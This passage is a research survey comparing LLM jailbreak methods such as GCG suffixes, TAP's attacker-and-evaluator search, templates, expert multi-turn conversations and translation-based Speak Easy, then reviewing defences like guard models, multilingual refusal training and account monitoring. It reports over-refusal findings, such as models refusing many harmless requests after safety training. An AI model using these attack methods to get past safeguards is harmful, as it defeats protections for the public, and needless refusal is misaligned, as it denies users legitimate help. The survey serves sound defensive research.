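Some of GCG's published success rates may also be too high, because studies such as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) count any reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

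Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of these requests, and nearly all of them succeeded. This suggests that plain wording can make a large difference, but the suffixes may still have contributed, so it doesn't show that rewording alone would have been enough.

### TAP: one model rewrites prompts for another

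TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) automates what a persistent user does by hand, which is to try a wording, read the reply, and try a better wording. Mehrotra and colleagues use an attacker model to write prompts, the target model to answer them, and an evaluator model to score the answers.

In each round, the attacker writes four new versions of every prompt still in use. The evaluator removes versions that no longer ask for the same thing. For instance, if the aim is to learn how to fold a paper boat, it would remove a question about how to dry a wet one. The program sends each remaining version to the target as a separate message, and the evaluator scores every reply from 1 to 10. The search ends when a reply scores 10 or after ten rounds. Until then, the ten best prompts go into the next round. TAP sends the target at most 400 messages, and usually far fewer.

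On 50 requests from AdvBench, TAP succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-4o, with an average of 16.2 messages per request. Against Claude 3 Opus it succeeded 60% of the time, with an average of 116.2 messages. GCG did better on Llama 2 7B, where it could use the parameters, succeeding 54% of the time to TAP's 4%. But GCG needed 256,000 tests, while TAP needed only 66 messages.

When the attacker wrote only one version of a prompt at a time instead of several, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues ran this search 40 times for each request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Removing the check for off-topic prompts lowered the rate from 84% to 72% and more than doubled the number of messages.

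These rates are based on the judgments of GPT-4, which also guided the search. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it wrongly counted 13% of failed attempts as successes. They also checked the replies by hand and report similar overall results.

TAP's prompts are readable, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag them. With Llama Guard checking the replies, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-4o, although the average number of messages rose to 50.

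The prompts also transfer better than GCG's suffixes, but unevenly. Of 42 prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, six on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2 7B. Mehrotra and colleagues ran the judge ten times on each reply and counted the prompt as successful if any verdict was positive, so these figures may be too high. GCG's scores of zero are more convincing because the same lenient rule applied to them.

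Mehrotra and colleagues write that anyone can use an automated attack without understanding language models. TAP needs no special hardware if the user can reach all three models over the internet, and it cost less than $3 per request in their tests. But the user still has to run a program, pay for access to the models, and find an attacker model that won't refuse, such as Vicuna 13B, which they used.

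### Ready-made templates

A jailbreak template is a prewritten prompt with a gap for the request. It might ask the model to play a character or answer as part of a story. Writing a good template takes an understanding of how models respond or a lot of trial and error, but people can use an existing template, or a published GCG suffix, just by copying and pasting it.

Mehrotra and colleagues note that attacks with fixed templates are easy to detect, since a company can search for the text. It can also add the template to its refusal training. A user who copies a template therefore has to find one that the company hasn't dealt with yet. Programs such as GPTFuzzer try to get around this by using a language model to vary templates that already work, but running such a program also takes technical skill.

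### Scores on the same requests

Chan and colleagues ran GCG, TAP and Speak Easy on the same four sets of test requests, and combined Speak Easy with each of the other two. The table shows the averages over the four sets, with success rates in per cent.

| Attack | GPT-4o, success rate | GPT-4o, HarmScore | Qwen2 72B, success rate | Llama 3.3 70B, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 9.2 | 0.180 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
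| GCG (transfer) | 8.5 | 0.155 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| Speak Easy | 55.5 | 0.759 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| GCG with Speak Easy | 56.5 | 0.791 | 35.6 | 39.9 |
| TAP (transfer) | 68.2 | 0.519 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| TAP with Speak Easy | 96.6 | 0.912 | 82.9 | 94.5 |

GCG did no better than a direct request on GPT-4o. TAP had a higher success rate than Speak Easy on all three models, but a lower HarmScore.

This disagreement probably reflects the attacks' selection methods. GPT-4o judged both the replies during TAP's search and the final success rate, so TAP kept prompts that scored well with the same judge. HarmScore favours Speak Easy because of its selection models and longer answers. Each attack therefore leads on the measure that most resembles its own selection method, so the table doesn't show which is stronger.

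Human judgement would be a fairer test. Chan and colleagues had people label replies from all six conditions when they validated HarmScore, but they don't report how many replies from each attack people considered harmful.

The comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage. Chan and colleagues calculated the suffixes on two Vicuna models and stopped after 100 rounds, compared with 500 in the original work. More rounds might have helped a little, but the full-length suffixes that Mehrotra and colleagues tested on GPT-4o also failed. The choice of models matters more, because Qwen2 and Llama 3.3 are open-weight and a skilled attacker could have calculated a suffix on each of them directly. The table shows how GCG performs for someone without access to the target's parameters, such as anyone outside OpenAI attacking GPT-4o.

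TAP had an advantage on GPT-4o because its search ran against that model. Only its attacks on the other two models were transferred. But its lead over Speak Easy was larger on those two, at about 24 percentage points compared with 13 on GPT-4o, so this advantage can't explain why TAP came out ahead.

Combining Speak Easy with TAP produced by far the strongest attack. TAP rewrites each of the three English questions before they are translated, so the user needs everything TAP requires as well as the translations. The combination lowered the success rate in only one case, from 77.8% to 71.3% on medical requests to Qwen2. The GCG suffix, by contrast, added almost nothing to Speak Easy, apparently because the request had already been split up.

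### Expert conversations against six algorithms

The best-known comparison of human conversations with automated attacks comes from the company Scale AI. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences on 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. Each defence protected a version of Llama 3 8B:

- RR uses circuit breakers, the method that Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested.
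- LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to stay safe when someone disturbs its internal representations.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply.
- CYGNET is a closed commercial system from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers.

The red-teamers had only black-box access, through a chat window. They had up to 30 minutes for each attempt and could send as many messages as they liked. If an attempt succeeded only partly, or a reviewer rejected it, another person started from scratch, so up to three people might work on the same behaviour. An attempt counted as a success only after passing checks by the red-teamer, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o.

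The six automated attacks each used a single message. GCG and AutoPrompt, an older gradient-based method, had access to the parameters of the three open defences. The other four, including PAIR, the simpler method that TAP builds on, had access only to the replies. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
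| Any of the automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |

On the three open defences, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, possibly with a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing them with the human result. Even with access to the model's parameters, GCG succeeded on only 2.9% of behaviours under RR and LAT. These defences worked well against the attacks researchers normally used to test them, but much less well against people.

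The judging was somewhat stricter for people, because Li and colleagues excluded human successes that reviewers had accepted but GPT-4o rejected, which were between 6% and 12% of those accepted. In other respects the conditions favoured people, who could have long conversations and use three settings for the randomness of the replies. Li and colleagues caution against reading the results as a direct contest or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

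The study also can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of using several turns. Crescendo, the obvious automated multi-turn attack to compare them with, is missing because its code wasn't public at the time. Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.6% took more than one turn, but nobody asked the red-teamers to try using only one.

Later work suggests that using multiple turns explains much of the gap between human and automated attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 54.2% of the time, close to the human attackers' 51.7% against RR, though the requests and judges differed. An automated attack could therefore match people once it used several turns, and Ha and colleagues' combined messages often worked in a single turn.

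These people had more experience with attacking models than ordinary users do. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before release, and they had a shared list of tactics from dozens of commercial projects. Some of these tactics, such as asking a series of questions that seem harmless separately, are close to everyday conversation, while others, such as hiding a request among unusual symbols, are not. Some attacks succeeded without any trick, since direct requests were among the tactics that worked against every defence.

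Even these experts took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes per successful attack, depending on the defence, excluding time spent on failed attempts. Li and colleagues describe human red-teaming as orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks.

A second experiment shows the limits of conversational skill. The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model, then asked red-teamers to recover the answers to 43 questions. This time there was no limit on individual attempts, and the team spent 240 hours in total. The red-teamers again did better than all six algorithms combined, by 25.6 percentage points, but their success rate was lower than against any of the HarmBench defences. They had no technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that this held them back. Unlearning may also have removed some of the answers, in which case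 no amount of skill would have recovered them.

Li and colleagues published the successful conversations as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a collection of 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages, or about five each. They removed the models' replies and many conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ha and colleagues took their conversations from this collection, as did Marx and Dunaiski. Several later results therefore start from a collection that contains no failed attempts.

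### Cost, detection and usefulness

The table compares these attacks. For TAP and Speak Easy, the cost per success is the cost per request divided by the success rate on GPT-4o.

| | GCG | TAP | Copied template | Expert conversation | Speak Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Parameters of at least one model | Replies from three models | Chat window | Chat window | Chat window and translation website |
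| Skill | Running research code | Running a program | None to copy, some to write | Long practice | Splitting the request well |
| Cost per success | 256,000 tests for a suffix, which others can reuse | At most about $3.20 | One message per try | 13 to 17 minutes, without failures | About 32 messages |
| Transfer | Poor on later commercial models | Good between GPT models, poor on Claude 3 Opus | Varies with the template | English scripts worked in 72.7% of runs on seven models | The user can repeat the method on any model |
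| Detection | Easy, because the text is nonsense | Harder, because the text is readable | Easy once the company knows the text | Hard from single messages | Hard from single messages |
| Usefulness of the answer | HarmScore 0.155 | HarmScore 0.519 | Varies | Reviewers checked that it met the request | HarmScore 0.759, on a measure that favours it |

The figures come from different experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, so they show only rough differences between the attacks. HarmScore also doesn't check whether an answer is correct. This could matter most for TAP, because the highest jailbreak tax that Nikolić and colleagues reported came from a similar attack. Speak Easy's plain questions may reduce accuracy less, but nobody has measured this.

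A person without technical skill can realistically either copy a template or hold a conversation with the model. A template is quicker while it works. A conversation takes longer, but it leaves no fixed text for a company to recognise, and the user can change it when it fails. On current evidence, TAP has a higher success rate than conversation, so the main advantage of conversation is that it needs little equipment.

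### Leaving the conversation to a model

In 2026, researchers are studying reasoning models that plan and carry out entire jailbreak conversations with other models on their own. This work builds on TAP, in which a model writes the prompts and a program decides which to keep. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks in which a jailbroken model then improves its methods for getting past safeguards.

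"No technical skill" is harder to define when a user delegates the attack to a model. If the model splits the request or steers the conversation, the user only has to say what he wants, and success depends on the model's ability instead of his own.

A user who asks a model to write the jailbreak still needs one that will help. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT would not when participants asked it for a whole jailbreak. An open-weight model with weaker safeguards might agree, but if it could also answer the harmful question, the user could ask it directly. Delegation is therefore most useful when a weaker model that will help can write prompts that jailbreak a stronger one. TAP shows that this is possible, since Vicuna 13B wrote the prompts that succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4, although GPT-4 also served as the evaluator.

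The user also has to pass messages between the two models. A program can do this, but for a dozen or so messages the user could copy the text by hand from one chat window to the other, which takes about as much skill as copying a template. Unlike a template, the attacking model's text is new each time, so a company can't stop the attack by searching for known wording.

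## Defences against multi-turn, multilingual misuse

If a company has no known jailbreak wording to search for, it has to detect misuse from the purpose of the conversation, the content of the answer or the behaviour of the account. Using any of these signals can also lead it to flag innocent users.

### Training models on conversations

A defence that stops most single-turn attacks can still fail in a conversation, as Crescendo's success against circuit breakers showed. A developer can therefore train on conversations too, using the same loss as for single messages and including the whole history in the prompt x. The right reply then depends on the turn. In the lemonade-stand conversation, the model should answer the question about sugar but decline once the user's questions have made the purpose clear.

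The training data also need contrasting examples. If the price of a cold drink came up only in conversations about forbidden lemonade stands, the model might learn to refuse that question from anyone. Including a conversation in which an economics student asks the same question and gets an answer would push the model to use the conversation history instead. Such data take more work to produce than a list of forbidden requests, because every turn needs a reply and someone has to decide where the help should stop.

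### The cost of rereading a conversation

A guard model can also look for the purpose of a conversation. If it rereads the conversation from the beginning after every turn, it reads a total of n(n+1)/2 turns over an n-turn conversation, or 55 turns for a ten-turn conversation.

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) proposes shortening conversations so that a guard model has less text to process. It adapts "multi-turn to single-turn" (M2S), the technique Ha, Kim and colleagues used to combine a jailbreak conversation into one message. The shortened version uses the same three formats (bullets, numbers and program code), keeps the user's messages and drops the model's replies.

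Let U be the average length of a user message in tokens and R that of a reply. Kim assumes that the usual method first has to generate the replies and then trains the guard on every partial conversation, so that it can detect an attack at any turn. The total number of tokens for one conversation is

$$T_{\text{full}} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}U + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}R + \frac{n(n+1)}{2}(U+R)$$

The first two terms count the tokens used to generate the replies, and the last counts the tokens used in training. The compressed method needs about nU tokens. If messages and replies are equally long, the ratio between the two methods is 2n + 1, or 21 for ten turns. Kim's training set held 779 conversations with an average of 10.6 user turns. The compressed method used 169,000 tokens on it and the other method used 15.7 million, a ratio of 93, because the replies were nearly eight times as long as the user's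 messages.

Much of this saving comes from what Kim counts rather than from compression. In Kim's count, the usual method trains on every partial conversation, while the compressed method trains only on the complete one. The count also includes generating replies, which a company with records of real chats already has. Kim's figures imply that the saving would be roughly ninefold if both methods trained once on each complete conversation. Compression also cut the average input for one guard model in use from 3,231 tokens to 173.

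Kim tested the method on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks. The table gives recall, the percentage of attacks that the guard detected, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bullets | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

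Kim's headline result is that compressing conversations into bullet points raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 54.9% to 93.8%. In the other eight comparisons, compression lowered recall, and Llama Guard lost about two thirds or more of its detections. The baseline for the one success also looks odd, because Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three runs on full conversations, while the results for every other configuration varied from run to run.

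Recall alone can't show that a guard is useful, because a guard that flagged every conversation would score 100%. Kim reports false alarms only for Llama Guard, in a single run on a smaller test with 93 harmless conversations. It caught 98.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.1% (one) of the harmless conversations with bullets or numbers. The false-alarm rate of the winning Qwen3Guard configuration is unknown.

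In a Crescendo conversation, the model writes the harmful words. Dropping the model's replies removes those words, so a guard that sees only the user's messages may find nothing to flag. Kim acknowledges that the method can miss a model that has begun to comply, and that nobody has tested it against attackers who know about the compression.

### Safety training in more languages

Safety tests in English can overstate or understate how safe a model is in other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open models on HarmBench requests in 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful replies to the original English requests but complied with 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% in English and only 5.3% in translation.

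One defence is to train the model to refuse in more languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how many languages this takes. They built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in twelve European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with public copies of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused because another developer had removed the refusal direction. They trained these copies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another without a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after training on different languages.

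| Training languages | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, refusal removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages without English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's original model | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

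The low-resource group here consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more web text than Zulu.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone isn't enough. The results for the larger, 70B model support this, most clearly in Slovenian, where it gave harmful replies to 19.8% of prompts after English-only training and 1.5% after training on a balanced mixture of all twelve languages. However, the mixture contained twelve times as many examples as the English set, so the difference could be partly due to the amount of training. The smaller model was safer in the low-resource languages after English-only training than after training on the mixture, although the paper's text describes the mixture as best for both models.

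Each single-language training run used the same amount of data. After English-only training, the 8B model gave harmful replies to an average of 2.7% of prompts in the other eleven languages. After Latvian-only training, the average for the other eleven was 22.0%. Refusal evidently carries over better from some languages than from others, and English was the best single source. But English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to reply in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian to users who wrote in those languages, which makes it less useful to people who ask harmless questions.

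Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The main results don't cover over-refusal, which is a concern because every prompt in the data is harmful and every preferred reply is a refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a Llama 3.1 8B model from the RefusEU project on MultiJail. It gave almost no harmful replies in nine languages, eight of which were not in RefusEU, while the original model averaged 3.3%. This result doesn't rule out over-refusal, since a model that refused nearly everything would get the same score.

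### Harmless twins

Neuwinger and colleagues built their own training data to address over-refusal. They take a harmful prompt, replace the words that make it harmful with a labelled gap, and translate the resulting template. They then fill the gap in the new language with either harmful or harmless words. For example, if paper boats were a harmful topic, the template "How do I fold a [paper object] from one sheet?" would produce a request about a boat, which the model should refuse, and one about a crane, which it should answer. Some versions use local groups, institutions or events, which a plain translation would miss.

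The training data cover 44 languages. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on refusals and helpful answers, then applied DPO to pairs of the models' own replies. The table shows average percentages on HarmBench requests and their harmless counterparts in languages other than English.

| Model | Harmful replies: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Harmless requests refused: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
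|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Apertus gave fewer harmful replies and refused fewer harmless requests. Llama gave far fewer harmful replies but refused slightly more harmless requests. Olmo became much safer, but it refused about 20% of harmless requests, up from about 3%.

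Some of these "harmless" requests may deserve caution. When safety experts reviewed a sample, they agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Most of the extra refusals after fine-tuning were partial or hedged answers rather than outright refusals. Fine-tuning therefore probably hurt users less than the table suggests. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in refusals for Olmo, because the test used the same requests before and after fine-tuning.

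The benefits extended to 16 languages that were not in the training data. On translated requests in these languages, the share of harmful replies fell from 11.0% to 2.3% for Apertus, from 15.1% to 3.3% for Olmo and from 16.0% to 2.1% for Llama. For all three models, the final rate was within about a percentage point of the rate in the training languages.

Averages over many languages hide some failures. In Zulu, which was not in the training data, Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although Amharic was in the training data. One possible reason is that Olmo's Amharic had been too poor to produce harmful answers and improved with training. In Swahili, Olmo's refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, so the added safety would have made it much less useful to Swahili speakers.

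The training also reduced other abilities. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.0% to 63.6%. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the general instruction data and part to the aggressive fine-tuning.

As an alternative to safety training in many languages, *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence that uses a refusal direction calculated from English prompts. Its developers tested it on 100 harmful prompts in English, Spanish and Chinese, and classified all the replies by hand. Without the defence, Mistral 7B gave harmful replies to 12% of the Spanish prompts, and the defence closed that gap. But Spanish and Chinese are high-resource languages. If a model's internal signal of harm is weak or absent in Yoruba and Zulu, as Ifebi and colleagues suggest, an English direction might not help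 in those languages.

### Guard models in African languages

A company can also train a better filter instead of changing the model. Azime and colleagues, who had found that many filters perform poorly in African languages, used their AfriGuard data to train two small classifiers, one to decide whether a prompt is safe and the other to identify the type of harm. Each has 270 million parameters and performed about as well as filters up to 30 times its size, so a company could run them cheaply on every message. The classifiers still did worse in the African languages than in English.

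Large general-purpose models recognised unsafe prompts better than most specialised filters did. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, reached an average F1 of 90.6%. Some specialised filters tended to flag harmless prompts, including PolyGuard, which had handled mixed-language prompts well.

Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned two chat models on the AfriGuard data. The models then gave fewer garbled replies to harmful requests and more often refused properly or redirected the user.

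None of these studies tests a defence on conversations that are both multi-turn and multilingual. The training studies and AfriGuard use single prompts, and Neuwinger and colleagues name multi-turn attacks as a next step. Kim's tests use conversations but don't compare languages. Singhania and colleagues used multi-turn, multilingual conversations, as did Marx and Dunaiski, but both studies measured how often models failed and added no new defence. A developer could train a model on Neuwinger's data and put a conversation-level guard in front of it, but there is no evidence yet on how well the two would work together.

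### Checking the answer

An output filter checks the model's reply, so it doesn't need to detect how the user obtained it. For example, a filter set to block plans for lemonade stands can block one even if the user started with the history of street trading and every question looked innocent. The same applies if the user asked in Zulu, as long as the filter works in the language of the reply.

A harmful passage can be hard to spot in a long, mostly harmless reply. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) presents FragGuard, which splits a reply into fragments and has other language models check them. In tests on models that accept images as well as text, FragGuard reduced the success rate of a three-turn attack by about four percentage points more than checking the whole reply did.

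Checking text in smaller fragments doesn't help against decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. To catch this, a filter has to consider all the answers together. Anthropic's newer classifiers can do this within a single chat, because they judge a reply in the context of the conversation.

Filters also make mistakes that a persistent attacker can find. TAP, for example, got past Llama Guard by sending more messages. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's view that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse.

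OpenAI combines several checks on GPT-5.6. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), it screens replies while the model is generating them, and may pause a high-risk request so that a more capable model can review it. OpenAI warned that these checks might block or delay some legitimate requests during the preview.

### Separate chats, accounts and models

A guard model can't connect questions that a user asks in separate chats, so the company has to look at the whole account. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI monitors patterns of misuse across accounts, partly to tell attackers from security researchers.

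Such monitoring might be especially effective against Speak Easy, because an account that sends the same three questions in six languages within a few minutes leaves an unusual record, even if every answer is harmless. Translators and language learners may leave similar records, though, and nobody appears to have tested whether a monitor could distinguish them from attackers.

The user can avoid account monitoring by opening several accounts, or by asking ChatGPT about the recipe, Claude about the costs and Gemini about the best places to sell. Each company then has only a fragment of the conversation. If one of the models runs on the user's own computer, no company has a record of that part. Companies could share data about their users, but this would collect innocent people's questions about sugar and tables in one place. Even for monitoring within its own products, OpenAI is looking for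 methods that preserve business customers' privacy.

The remaining option is for every model to refuse each harmless part, which would also mean turning away cooks, campers, joggers and economics students who ask for the same things.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent users if few conversations are malicious. Let π be the share of malicious conversations, r the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of innocent conversations that it flags by mistake. The number of false alarms for each correct one is

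$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,f}{\pi\,r}$$

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches all of these but also flags 1% of innocent conversations. Out of a million conversations, the filter would flag all 100 malicious ones and 9,999 innocent ones, or about 100 false alarms for each correct one. If a company blocked every flagged account, about 99% of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong.

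Better detection barely changes this. A filter with the 93.8% recall of Kim's best configuration would produce 107 false alarms per correct one instead of 100. The false-alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall to 0.01% before innocent and malicious users were about equally common among those flagged. To be reasonably confident that a filter had reached that rate, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm, whereas Kim's false-alarm test used 93.

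A second check can reduce the number of innocent conversations that are wrongly flagged. If a more capable model reviews the flagged conversations, clears 99% of the roughly 10,000 innocent ones and keeps 90 of the 100 malicious ones, about 100 innocent conversations remain flagged alongside the 90 malicious ones. This assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first, but a chemistry student's question may well look dangerous to both.

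Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, at least if false alarms are random. With a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation, an innocent user has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering three or more in ten conversations. But false alarms aren't random. Locksmiths and security researchers ask suspicious-looking questions every working day, so an account monitor could wrongly single them out.

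A company can instead check who its users are. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to cybersecurity professionals it has vetted. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that this model completed 95% of the sensitive security requests in an internal OpenAI benchmark, while the standard model with its guardrails completed 1.5%. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for such work, so the guardrails don't account for the whole difference, but the gap gives some idea of how much legitimate work the standard safeguards can block. Vetting suits a profession with identifiable members, but a company can hardly vet everyone who asks about an everyday subject such as sugar.

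### Safety results for the newest models

Developers now test conversations as well as single messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, which use fixed prompts, and multi-turn jailbreaks. Its chapters on model safety and robustness have no heading for languages other than English, so any multilingual results would be within another test. OpenAI reported a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity jailbreaks, but Astra's refusals in that area may not be typical of its refusals on fraud or harassment.

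Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. The commentator thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking on OpenAI's own jailbreak tests.

Anthropic has also published multi-turn results, including a comparison in which claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. A system prompt takes little work to write, and a company can change it at any time, but it protects only people who use that company's product. Other businesses that build services on the same model have to write their own system prompts.

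Independent tests cover some recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they usually examine either multi-turn or multilingual misuse, not both. MT-JailBench found large differences between developers in multi-turn conversations, and AfriGuard tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash with single prompts in African languages. Talokar and colleagues came closest to testing both, with automated multi-turn attacks in seven languages, but they tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as tool-using agents rather than as chat models.

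Outside researchers may soon be able to examine defences that they can't observe by chatting with a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors inside the company could in principle measure how often the filters flag innocent conversations, and whether this happens more often in Swahili than in English.
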